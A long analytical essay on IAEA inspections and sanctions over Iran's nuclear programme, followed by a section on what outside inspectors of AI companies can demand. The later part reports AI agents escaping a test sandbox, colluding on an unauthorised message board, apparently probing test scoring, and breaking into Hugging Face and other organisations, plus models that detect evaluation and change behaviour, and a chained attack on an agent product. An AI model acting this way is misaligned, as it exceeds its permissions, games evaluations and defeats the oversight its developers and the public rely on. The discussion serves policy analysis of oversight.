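Inspectors used the Protocol to visit undeclared places at short notice. In 2005 Iran also twice let them into buildings at Parchin, a military complex. At Lavizan-Shian, a suspected research site in Tehran, Iran had demolished the buildings and removed soil before the inspectors came in 2004.

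By November 2003 the Board knew about nearly two decades of undeclared work, but it did not find Iran non-compliant, because the three European governments wanted to protect their agreement. In August 2005 Iran restarted its uranium conversion plant. The following month the Board found, by 22 votes to 1 with 12 abstentions, including China and Russia, that the old breaches amounted to non-compliance. Most of the evidence was two years old, so the finding depended more on the failed negotiations than on anything inspectors had discovered since.

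On 4 February 2006 the Board voted 27 to 3, with 5 abstentions, to report Iran to the Council. This time China and Russia voted in favour. Two days later Iran told the Agency that it would stop applying the Protocol, which had given inspectors their best access. Iran's parliament had already passed a law requiring the government to stop if the Board made a referral.

### Six resolutions

The Council first demanded that Iran suspend enrichment, then added sanctions when it refused.

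| Resolution | Date | For–against–abstaining | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1696 | July 2006 | 14–1–0 | Demands that Iran suspend enrichment within a month |
| 1737 | December 2006 | 15–0–0 | Restricts nuclear and missile trade; freezes assets; orders Iran to give the IAEA the access it requests |
| 1747 | March 2007 | 15–0–0 | Bans Iranian arms exports; freezes more assets |
| 1803 | March 2008 | 14–0–1 | Adds travel bans; calls for cargo inspections |
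| 1835 | September 2008 | 15–0–0 | Repeats the demands without new sanctions |
| 1929 | June 2010 | 12–2–1 | Bans sales of major weapons to Iran; restricts missile work; creates a panel of experts |

No permanent member voted against any of these resolutions or abstained. The dissenters were elected members: Qatar in 2006, Indonesia in 2008, and Brazil, Turkey and Lebanon in 2010. Brazil and Turkey had just negotiated a fuel exchange with Iran and thought sanctions would wreck it. China and Russia voted in favour but demanded milder texts, and Russia protected the power station it was building at Bushehr from the sanctions.

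On paper, this combination of authority and backing was close to what ElBaradei had asked for in Iraq. Resolution 1737 made access binding under Chapter VII, and the Council was about as united as it ever is, but Iran ignored the demands. After Resolution 1747, Iran went back to the old rule on new plants, although the Agency said it could not change the rule on its own. By then it was building another enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow. It told the Agency about Fordow in September 2009, four days before the American, British and French leaders announced that they knew. Iran had fewer than 200 centrifuges at Natanz when the Board referred it to the Council, and more than 19,000 across its plants by late 2013.

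From 2012, American banking restrictions and a European oil embargo cut Iran's oil exports by about half. These measures went well beyond what the Council had ordered, though its resolutions made them easier to justify to reluctant governments. In 2013 Iran elected a president who wanted a settlement, and the United States stopped insisting that Iran give up enrichment altogether. It is hard to say which of these changes mattered most, but seven years of pressure alone had not restored any of the access that Iran withdrew in 2006.

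### The inspection terms of 2015

In July 2015 Iran reached a deal with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. It agreed to keep no more than 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium, measured as uranium hexafluoride, and to enrich no further than 3.67% for fifteen years. In return the others would lift their nuclear sanctions. The main inspection terms were:

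- daily access to Natanz on request for 15 years, with electronic seals and monitors that measured enrichment continuously
- surveillance of the workshops that made centrifuge rotors and bellows for 20 years
- monitoring of uranium concentrate from the mines and mills for 25 years
- voluntary application of the Additional Protocol, with Iran to seek ratification within about eight years
- early notice of new plants, with no return to the 180-day rule.

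Surveillance of the workshops went beyond the Protocol. To build a secret enrichment plant, Iran would also have needed a secret uranium supply and a secret centrifuge factory.

The deal also set a time limit for disputes over undeclared sites. If the Agency asked to visit one, Iran had 14 days to let inspectors in or satisfy them by other means. A commission of the eight parties then had 7 days to decide what Iran should do, and Iran had 3 days to do it. Five votes were enough, so the United States, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union could outvote Iran, Russia and China.

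Critics in Washington complained that these 24 days would give Iran time to remove evidence. The worry is reasonable for computers, documents or a test rig that uses no nuclear material. It is weaker for uranium, because inspectors had found uranium particles at Kalaye Electric even after months of delay and a renovation.

### How snapback reversed the veto

The deal's harder problem was punishment. If the Council lifted its sanctions and Iran later cheated, China or Russia could veto new ones. If the Council only suspended them for short periods, the United States could refuse to renew the suspension and Iran would have little reason to sign. Resolution 2231, which the Council adopted unanimously on 20 July 2015, dealt with this through a procedure that people soon called snapback:

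1. Any state in the deal could notify the Council that it believed another party had seriously failed to perform its commitments.
2. The Council then had 30 days to vote on a resolution keeping the sanctions lifted. If no member had proposed one within ten days, the Council's president had to.
3. If the resolution passed, nothing changed.
4. If it failed for any reason, including one veto, the six earlier resolutions applied again at the end of the 30 days.

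Under Resolution 2231, a permanent member could use its veto, which normally blocks sanctions, to restore them by vetoing a resolution to keep them lifted. China and Russia were giving up much of their power to block sanctions on Iran, but only sanctions they had already voted for, and only for ten years. If the old sanctions had not returned by 18 October 2025, Resolution 2231 would expire and the Council would close the case.

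The effect on q, the chance of punishment after detection, is easy to work out. Let s be the chance that a given permanent member wants to punish a violation. Ordinary sanctions need all five to go along, while snapback needs only one that will both complain and use its veto. So

ordinary sanctions: q ≤ the lowest s

snapback: q ≥ the highest s

Suppose that s is 0.9 for three members and 0.2 for two. Ordinary sanctions would then follow at most 20% of the time, and snapback at least 90%. In the earlier invented example, q had to exceed 0.25, so the inspectorate would be useful with snapback but not with ordinary sanctions.

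Snapback had drawbacks. It restored every sanction or none, so it suited a large breach better than a small one. The accuser did not have to prove its case, and Iran had to trust that its most hostile counterpart would not use the procedure without cause. The resolution also did not compensate Iran if another party stopped keeping its promises.

### The American exit and the loss of access

The last of these gaps appeared first. The IAEA repeatedly reported that Iran was within the deal's limits, but on 8 May 2018 the United States left the deal and restored its own sanctions. Iran lost much of its reward under the deal even though detection had worked.

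In the version of the model used for North Korea, compliance is worthwhile when p × B > G, where B is the reward a state loses if inspectors catch it cheating. With p at 0.9, G at 10 and B at 15, the left side is 13.5 and Iran complies. If American sanctions reduce B to 5, the left side falls to 4.5, and even perfect inspection would not make compliance worthwhile. Iran waited a year, then began to exceed the deal's limits in stages.

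In August 2020 the United States tried to trigger snapback, arguing that Resolution 2231 still named it as a participant. Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members objected, and the Council's president declined to act. The United States announced that the sanctions had returned, but almost all other governments carried on as before, and the next US administration withdrew the claim. In practice, snapback depended on other governments accepting that someone had triggered it, although it was supposed to be automatic.

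After the assassination of a leading Iranian nuclear scientist in November 2020, Iran's parliament ordered the government to end the extra inspections unless sanctions relief came soon. Iran stopped applying the Protocol on 23 February 2021. The Agency's cameras kept recording, with Iran holding the recordings, but in June 2022 Iran removed 27 of the cameras. The Agency could no longer say how many centrifuges Iran had made. By then Iran had also started enriching uranium to 60%.

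Inspectors kept their routine access to the declared enrichment plants under the old safeguards agreement. Just before the war of June 2025, this narrow mandate still allowed them to give a precise figure of 440.9 kilograms for Iran's stockpile of uranium enriched to 60%.

Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for each atom of uranium-235. At 60% enrichment, it has two atoms of uranium-238 for every three of uranium-235, so nearly all the unwanted atoms have been removed. The 440.9-kilogram stockpile contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235 (440.9 × 0.6), enough for about ten bombs by the IAEA's rule of thumb of 25 kilograms each. Rafael Grossi gave the same number but added that this did not mean Iran had a weapon.

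Iran tended to answer institutional pressure by withdrawing whatever cooperation it regarded as voluntary or temporary.

| Date | Pressure | Iran's response |
|---|---|---|
| February 2006 | Board refers Iran to the Council | Stops applying the Protocol |
| March 2007 | Resolution 1747 | Abandons early notice of new plants |
| June 2022 | Board criticises Iran's lack of cooperation | Removes 27 cameras |
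| November 2025 | Board demands an account of the uranium | Ends an inspection arrangement agreed in Cairo |

Pressure sometimes helped inspectors gain access. Iran reached the agreements of 2003 and 2015 when it faced a threat and also had an offer. But it applied the Protocol for only about two years the first time and five the second, and never ratified it. Unlike in most countries, voluntary access did not become an obligation in Iran, partly because Iran found it too useful as a bargaining chip.

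### June 2025

Inspectors had found traces of uranium at several places Iran had not declared, and Iran's explanations did not satisfy them. Early in June 2025, Grossi warned that Iran's failure to cooperate fully was preventing independent verification (UN News, *Lack of cooperation from Iran hampers nuclear checks, says atomic energy watchdog*, 2025). On 12 June the Board found Iran in non-compliance by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. China and Russia voted against. The Board did not yet refer the matter to the Council.

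Israel began bombing Iran the next day. On 22 June the United States struck Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. The IAEA stopped its inspections when the attacks began, and at the end of the month it withdrew all its inspectors for their safety.

Iranian officials said the Agency had supplied the justification for the attack, The Jerusalem Post reported. The timing looked bad, though Israel had its own intelligence and did not plan an attack of that size overnight. American and Iranian negotiators had been due to meet again that weekend. Another government deciding whether to admit inspectors may care more that the bombing followed the finding than whether the finding caused it.

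The attack also cancelled the inspection of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran had declared shortly before. Inspectors were due to visit on the day the bombing started, and they have never been inside. The Associated Press reports that the Agency still does not know the plant's exact location or whether it holds nuclear material.

### Cairo and the return of sanctions

On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the Agency. According to Iran International, the law gave the Supreme National Security Council control over inspectors' access. Grossi responded that a state could not suspend a safeguards agreement under any circumstances.

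On 28 August, seven weeks before Resolution 2231 was due to expire, Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback. They offered to delay it if Iran restored inspections, accounted for its uranium and resumed talks with Washington. Twelve days later in Cairo, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, signed an arrangement for inspections and reports covering all of Iran's declared facilities, including the bombed ones. The threat of snapback probably helped produce the arrangement.

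The Europeans did not think Iran had done enough. On 19 September a Council vote to keep the sanctions lifted failed without a veto, with four members in favour, nine against and two abstaining. A week later, a Chinese and Russian proposal for a six-month delay failed by the same numbers. On the eve of the deadline Araghchi told the Council that inspectors were at work in Iran, while a senior Iranian lawmaker called reports of inspections "sheer lies", according to Iran International. The sanctions returned on 27 September.

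Inspections at undamaged sites resumed for a time. In a November statement published by Iran Watch, the IAEA (2025) said inspectors had visited many of the facilities unaffected by the attacks, so the Associated Press is wrong that Bushehr is the only place they have inspected since the June war. On 20 November the Board asked Iran for a full account of its enriched uranium, and Iran declared the Cairo arrangement over the same day.

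### Sanctions that two permanent members reject

China, Russia and Iran call snapback "legally and procedurally invalid from the outset", in a letter quoted by Rudaw. They argue that the Europeans had broken their promises of sanctions relief and skipped the deal's procedure for settling disputes. In their view, a party that disowns an agreement can't keep its rights under it. They add that Resolution 2231 ended on schedule in October 2025. China's representative said in a meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Non-proliferation* that the Council had therefore concluded its work on Iran.

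The argument about broken promises has some moral weight, especially after 2018, but the text of the resolution favours the Europeans. It requires only that a participant notify the Council of what it *believes* is a serious failure, and it cancels the October expiry if the old sanctions have already returned. No court has ruled on this, though, and a government that wants to trade with Iran can adopt the Chinese and Russian reading.

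Sanctions also need people to run them. The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026) reports that the sanctions committee had no chair and could not work. Diplomats said China and Russia had rejected all eight experts the UN Secretariat proposed for the monitoring panel in April. On 17 September 2026 the two countries vetoed the panel's renewal, with 11 members in favour and 2 abstaining. Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026) reports that Russia told the Council the meeting itself had no legal basis. Britain replied that the sanctions remained binding on every UN member.

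China defended its veto in the General Assembly two weeks later. It blamed the deadlock on the American withdrawal from the deal and on "two rounds of strikes against Iran in the midst of negotiations", as Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026) reports.

Resolution 2231 reversed the effect of the veto only for the return of the sanctions. The ordinary rules still applied to appointing a chair, choosing experts and renewing the panel, so China and Russia could end this panel just as Russia had ended the one for North Korea. Even a permanent panel could not have forced Chinese or Russian customs officers to stop a ship.

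### A second war and a second referral

In January 2026 the Agency warned Iran that, without information and access, it could not conclude that declared material remained in peaceful use. Iran replied that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards legally unworkable and practically impossible. Tabnak, an Iranian news site, published this exchange in its condensed text of the Agency's November report. In February, satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic near the entrances to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60%.

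Grossi was advising American and Iranian negotiators in Geneva that month when talks again gave way to war. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran, killing its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Later strikes hit several nuclear sites. The Agency again stopped its inspections. On 10 July, DiCarlo told the Council that the Agency had reported carrying out no verification on the ground (DiCarlo, 2026, *USG DiCarlo urges constructive engagement towards peaceful resolution of Iran nuclear issue*).

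On 10 June 2026 the Board repeated its finding of non-compliance and added that the Agency could not verify that Iran had diverted no nuclear material to weapons. A week later Presidents Donald Trump and Masoud Pezeshkian signed a memorandum under which, as part of a final agreement, Iran would dilute its enriched uranium inside the country with the IAEA watching. Grossi said that inspections would go ahead and that he was working on the arrangements, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). By 8 July, when Trump declared the memorandum over, inspectors had not reached the uranium.

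On 9 September the Board referred Iran to the Council for the first time in twenty years, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. China, Russia and Niger voted against. China and Russia had supported the 2006 referral, and their change of position is the biggest difference between the two. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) described Council action as unlikely. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation, called the referral "an exercise in futility" in AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

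The Council met on the referral on 27 October. China and Russia tried to keep it off the agenda but lost by 11 votes to 2, with Pakistan and Somalia abstaining, according to News' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026). The vote six weeks earlier on the panel to monitor Iran's trade had the same totals but was vetoed. The veto does not apply to procedural votes, so the Western members could hold the meeting.

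Grossi told the members that remote monitoring had found no sign of Iran repairing or rebuilding the bombed facilities. "However, nothing replaces access", he added, according to Arab News. He suggested returning to the Cairo arrangement. China's ambassador said neither the Council nor the Agency should still be considering the case, according to ABNA, an Iranian news agency.

In its report of 13 November, the Agency expressed "increasing concern" about the plant at Isfahan, which inspectors had not visited. Inspectors should normally verify material enriched this highly every month, but they had not seen Iran's for well over a year. When the Board met the following week, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). The only inspections of the previous quarter had been at the Bushehr power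 station, which runs on Russian fuel enriched to 4.5%.

On 29 November Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the Agency could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes (*The Times of Israel* liveblog). Inspectors still had no date for returning to the bombed sites.

### Can attacks suspend a legal duty?

Grossi argues that Iran's safeguards agreement is still in force because Iran is still in the NPT, and that the agreement contains no clause that lets one side suspend it. Iran could give notice of withdrawal from the treaty, but it has not. If every threatened state could stop inspections on its own authority, safeguards would fail in the crises where other governments most need them.

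Iran doesn't claim to have left the system. It says it will resume full safeguards when conditions allow, and that normal inspection is "materially impracticable" until then (Press TV's *Routine nuclear inspections ‘impossible’ amid aggression*, 2026). At the November Board meeting, China and Russia joined Iran in asking for an end to threats and credible assurances against further attacks (Al-Manar's *Iran, China, Russia Tie IAEA Verification to End of ‘Unprovoked Aggression’*). Iran's mission in Vienna also objects that one of the attackers sits on the Board that judges it (Mehr News' *Iran lashes out at IAEA BoG's "flawed resolutions"*).

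Iran's explanation is partly persuasive. Collapsed tunnels and unexploded bombs are real obstacles, and Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* quotes the Agency as accepting that the attacks created "an unprecedented situation". The explanation is much weaker for the undamaged facilities that Iran has also kept closed. It also doesn't account for Iran's failure to send a report on the uranium, which wouldn't require inspectors to enter a damaged tunnel.

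Iran's better argument for withholding the letter is that its enemies would learn from it where to strike. It has complained to the Agency about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and it wants guarantees of confidentiality. It has grounds to doubt the Agency's secrecy, since Reuters and the Associated Press both saw the confidential November report on the day the Agency circulated it. Still, Iran could negotiate a promise of better secrecy, and it has shown little interest in the "technical and gradual measures" that Grossi proposes.

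Eslami's complaint about the lack of condemnation is only half right. Grossi has said repeatedly that nobody should ever attack nuclear facilities and that such attacks violate the UN Charter and the Agency's Statute, but he has avoided condemning the United States and Israel by name. Doing so would be difficult for an inspectorate that depends on American money and intelligence, and Iran can fairly ask whether he would be as careful if a weaker country had carried out the attacks.

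### When force helps inspectors

The Council responded more clearly in 1981, when Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor. Its members, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack in Resolution 487 and called it a serious threat to the safeguards system. The resolution carried no penalty, but it put the Council on the side of the inspectors. In 2025 and 2026 the United States was one of the attackers and could veto any similar text.

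Supporters of the strikes can point out that the bombing destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating, and that the Agency has seen no attempt to rebuild them. Iran had kept enriching uranium despite six resolutions, two sets of sanctions and repeated findings by the Board. Someone who cares mainly about how soon Iran could produce a large arsenal may think the damage was worth the loss of inspections.

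The strikes left the uranium unaccounted for. A few hundred kilograms would fit in a small number of vehicles, and a small hidden plant could finish enriching it. Before the war, the Agency measured this stock regularly. Now neither the Board nor the public has an independent way to check a claim that Iran has buried it, moved it or started using it, and such claims have led to war before.

Whether a threat of attack opens doors depends on what the threatened government expects after it opens them. Let r be the chance of attack if Iran refuses inspectors, a the chance of attack if it admits them, D the damage an attack would do, and S the value to Iran of keeping its uranium's location secret. Iran gains by admitting inspectors only if

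(r − a) × D > S

If D is 100 and S is 10, inspection has to reduce the risk of attack by more than ten percentage points. A larger D makes Iran more willing to admit inspectors only while a is smaller than r. If Iran thinks inspectors' reports will guide the next strike, a may be higher than r, and heavier threats then make it less willing.

Iraq released the documents and the inspectors in 1991, expecting the pressure to ease if it did. Iran was talking to the United States before both wars and had agreed to a visit at Isfahan before the first, so it has little reason to believe that *a* is low. Jessica Mathews's 2002 plan for Iraq included an American promise not to invade while inspections were working, and Iran is now asking for something similar. Such a promise would be awkward for Washington, which would have to tolerate some uncertainty about the uranium while inspectors looked for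 it, but inspectors can hardly look for it under the present arrangement.

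## What inspectors of AI companies may demand today

No international body has a right to inspect an AI company. The outsiders who examined frontier models in 2026 were either invited by the developer or were officials using the law of one country or region. Those who were invited apparently saw more, but the developer could end their access whenever it chose.

### Testing by government institutes

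Britain's AI Security Institute, which the government set up in 2023, and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test new models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. Neither is a regulator. In August 2024, the US government announced voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after release. The British institute relies on similar arrangements.

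Outside testers can get quite deep access, as two examples in OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) show. The American testers examined ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. They found two previously unknown security flaws and combined them into an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The British testers examined safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI gave them unreleased versions of the safeguards, let them switch some protections off, and showed them the reasoning of its internal safety monitor.

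A member of the public testing the same product would mostly have seen refusals. But OpenAI decided which products the institutes saw, when and in what form, and it wrote this account. A company can legally refuse an institute access, give it days instead of weeks for testing, or withhold the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the records of its training.

Companies cooperate partly because they get free testing from outsiders with knowledge they lack, for example about nuclear weapons. This resembles the reciprocal inspections between Washington and Moscow, which lasted while each side gained more than it lost. A company probably has the least to gain relative to its risk just before a launch, when a bad result could cost it months of sales, but that is also when outside testing matters most.

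Even complete access may not show inspectors how a model behaves outside an evaluation. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, points out that recent models can detect when someone is evaluating them and adjust their behaviour, and argues that handing over weights and training logs does not solve this. Nuclear inspectors do not have this problem with their samples, because a uranium particle has the same isotopes whoever collects it.

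### The promises of autumn 2026

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, and committed Anthropic to the arrangement without waiting for others. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match the commitment, according to ANI, an Indian news agency. An embedded evaluator could follow a model through training and internal use, stages that a test shortly before release can't cover. The closest nuclear comparison is the resident inspectors at Yongbyon, who watched the frozen plants continuously.

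The value of embedding evaluators depends on the contract. An evaluator who can attend meetings but not read training logs may learn little, and one who needs the company's approval to publish can't warn anyone outside the company without it. The two companies could also end the arrangement, because their pledges gave no outsider a right to stay.

On 29 September, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding". It sets no penalty for a company that ignores a serious problem its auditor finds.

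Six weeks later, governments and companies signed a declaration in Paris. According to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers commit to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to install mechanisms to shut models down, including during training and internal use. They make a weaker commitment on outside evaluation, which they will support "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company could cite any of these qualifications to refuse an outside evaluator.

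Sources differ on who signed the declaration. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, along with ten companies and four civil society organisations. The Dutch list, published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits one company, Sakana AI. However, according to Elbalad, an Egyptian news site, Japan's chief cabinet secretary said Japan had decided not to sign because nobody should prejudge a particular approach at this stage. The declaration was open to new signatures, so Japan may have changed its mind, or either the Dutch list or the Elbalad report may be wrong.

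The Canadian version says the discussions showed an urgent need for results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The version in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) adds verification to that list. But the sentence only describes the meeting, so it doesn't require anyone to allow verification.

*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta stayed out of the Paris Call, although the American treasury secretary joined the talks. The text contains no shared limits on risk, and CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that it lacks means of enforcement. *International security of the AI* (Libnanews, 2026) notes that the French presidency gave no timetable or system of sanctions. Only two of the five permanent members of the Security Council signed, even counting Britain, and neither is home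 to the largest American or Chinese developers.

The governments promised to offer employees confidential ways to report serious risks without retaliation, which might help inspectors more than it first appears to. In Iraq, a defector revealed what years of inspections had failed to uncover. Similarly, an engineer who knows which training run went wrong could save an outside evaluator a lot of searching.

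### What the European Union can compel

The EU's AI Act of 2024 gives the European Commission powers over providers of general-purpose models on the European market. The Commission exercises these powers through its AI Office. The strictest duties apply to providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. These providers must assess and reduce the risks, test the models, protect them from theft and report serious incidents.

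The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. By early December it had used only the first of its four main powers on OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Article | What the Commission may do | Main condition | Used on OpenAI or Anthropic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand the documents the Act requires and any other information needed to judge compliance | It must state its purpose and set a deadline | Yes |
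| 92 | Evaluate the model or appoint experts to do it, with access that can include source code | The documents are insufficient, or it is investigating a systemic risk | No |
| 93 | Require changes, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | To demand risk reduction, it needs an evaluation that raised serious concern | No |
| 101 | Fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently, or refused documents or access | No |

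These articles give the Commission a better right to look inside a frontier model than any other government's published law provides. But before testing a model to check compliance, the Commission normally has to ask for documents, and it must consult a board of member states. It may also open a "structured dialogue" with the company at each stage. If the company offers commitments during a dialogue about risk reduction, the Commission can make them binding.

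The percentage sets the maximum fine for any company with a turnover above €500 million, because 3% of that is €15 million. To see how much pressure this creates, let F be the fine for refusing access, q the chance that the Commission imposes it, and S the cost to the company of showing what it has. Opening the records pays when

q × F > S

A hypothetical company with a turnover of €30 billion faces a fine, F, of at most €900 million. If it puts q at 0.2, it expects refusal to cost €180 million, and a trade secret could easily be worth more. If the Commission would also restrict the model, and the company's profit from European sales, M, is €5 billion, the expected cost rises to q × (F + M), or €1.18 billion. Losing the European market is therefore a much greater threat than the fine, at least for a company that sells a lot there.

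In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the EU AI Act. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the AI Office now has sole charge of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, which would include most well-known chatbots. For these systems the Office can inspect premises and interview people, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

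This power is the closest thing in AI law to on-site inspection, but Mondaq describes it as a power over AI systems and lists no similar right for the models they run on. Officials might enter a company's Dublin office to investigate a chatbot but have to rely on documents and remote access to examine its model. European law also doesn't allow them to enter a building in California. Iraq let inspectors into any site because a Security Council resolution required it to, and no such resolution binds the United States.

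### The first requests

The AI Office started using its powers within weeks. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first requests to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. The office asked developers of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor models in use. It also sent requests to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data. Chinese companies were among the recipients, according to Arab48, an Arabic-language news site.

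It is a little unclear how binding these letters were. According to Mondaq, the Act obliges model providers to answer, but a provider may ignore a "simple" request about an AI system as long as it does not send a misleading reply. Mätzler reports that the August letters were titled "Simple request for information". An unwilling company could exploit this ambiguity, but it would risk a formal decision, and companies with large European businesses have good reason to answer.

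More letters followed in October. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that each company received two requests in all, and that the Commission had their replies on 24 November. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in early December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. Its sources were anonymous, and a spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the replies.

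### American state laws

In the United States, the legal duties come from the states. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties apply to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, less than 0.2% of such a developer's yearly revenue. The law does not give officials the right to enter a laboratory and test a model.

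Illinois goes further and requires outside audits of developers above a size threshold. An audit differs from an inspection because auditors usually work under contract to the company they examine, while inspectors answer to whoever sent them. It therefore matters who picks the auditor, what the auditor may examine and who reads the full report. Still, covered companies must have an outside examiner, which all of the autumn promises leave optional.

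### Who got to look at the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of its AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) in an isolated environment. The agents found a previously unknown flaw in internal software, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

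Several organisations then looked into what had happened, with very different rights.

| Investigator | Right of access | What it could see | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Its own systems | The victim's side of the attack | Disclosure on 16 July |
| OpenAI | Its own systems | Whatever records it had kept | Report on 26 August |
| METR and Redwood Research, two private research organisations | OpenAI's consent | Records of the agents' behaviour | Reports on 26 August |
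| US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Federal investigative powers | Not public | Inquiry into several AI companies, confirmed on 30 September |
| EU AI Office | Article 91 of the AI Act | OpenAI's written replies | Under assessment in December |

METR found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked. It could not have made such detailed findings from outside, so OpenAI must have let it see much of what the agents did and wrote.

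METR worked with OpenAI's consent and published 44 days after the attack ended. The AI Office, which relied on compulsion, waited 134 days just for replies to its questions. Consent was faster here partly because OpenAI had its own reasons to find out what went wrong and to be seen doing so. The FTC's role is harder to judge, but Axios reported that the FTC's inquiry started before OpenAI's disclosure, so the attack can't have been the original cause.

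The weakness of the voluntary route is that OpenAI chose its investigators and controlled the records they worked from. Nuclear inspectors distinguish between a correct declaration and a complete one. METR could check that OpenAI's account of the July attack was correct, but it could not establish that there had been no other attacks. According to KultureGeek, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which of them had affected European companies, and how OpenAI and Anthropic had changed their risk assessments since. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), summarising a Euronews report, says the Office sent its requests because it found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient.

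Anthropic admitted three incidents in which its model, Claude, broke into outside organisations during tests. A partner company had misconfigured the test environment and left it connected to the internet. Claude got in mostly through weak passwords and poorly protected services. The question was fair because such an ordinary mistake could have happened elsewhere without anyone noticing.

With the full European powers to compel, the Commission could have gone further than METR in some respects. It could have ordered OpenAI to hand over its risk assessment for the test, its security documents and the agents' logs, and fined it for any misleading answers. If these left doubts, it could have appointed experts to repeat the test on the model. It could not have done what inspectors did in Iraq, where they turned up unannounced, copied whole hard drives and interviewed staff. Digital logs are easier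 to delete than calutrons are to move, so an order on 20 July to preserve everything might have been more useful than any request in October.

Whether the Act applies to the attack is also disputed, because it excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the law covers a model that escapes from its test environment, and Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026) reports that lawyers contest this. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they become applicable if the model gets out and affects the European market, as in the Hugging Face case.

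The companies would have a decent argument against this, because the exclusion for testing makes no exception for tests that go badly. The Commission's best reply is that Article 55 requires providers to reduce risks that stem from a model's *development*, which would mean little if the law covered nothing before release. Companies would also find it harder to claim the exclusion for a model already on sale when they tested it.

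The official's reading would be an odd basis for an inspectorate, though a court may well accept it. Inspectors would gain their rights only after a model had escaped, but the point of inspecting a test environment is to find the faulty connection before that happens.

### Did voluntary access lead to any of this?

Britain set up its institute before the EU could enforce anything, and the outside evaluations began before Illinois required audits. That sequence resembles nuclear safeguards in the 1990s, when a voluntary reporting scheme became part of the Additional Protocol. But the binding rules might have come anyway. Better evidence that voluntary practices lead to binding rules would be a law that copies such a practice, or legislators who say that the practice persuaded them.

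In the EU, a legal duty produced the voluntary arrangement, so the European powers are not an example on that test. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, two years before the British institute existed, and the final law of 2024 already set August 2026 as the start of enforcement. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed, is voluntary, but it came out in July 2025 as a way for companies to show that they comply with the Act.

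The October requests are a better example, though a limited one. Voluntary disclosure seems to have led directly to a compulsory question, because officials read what the companies had published and wanted more. But the Commission already had the legal power to ask, and disclosure changed only how it used that power.

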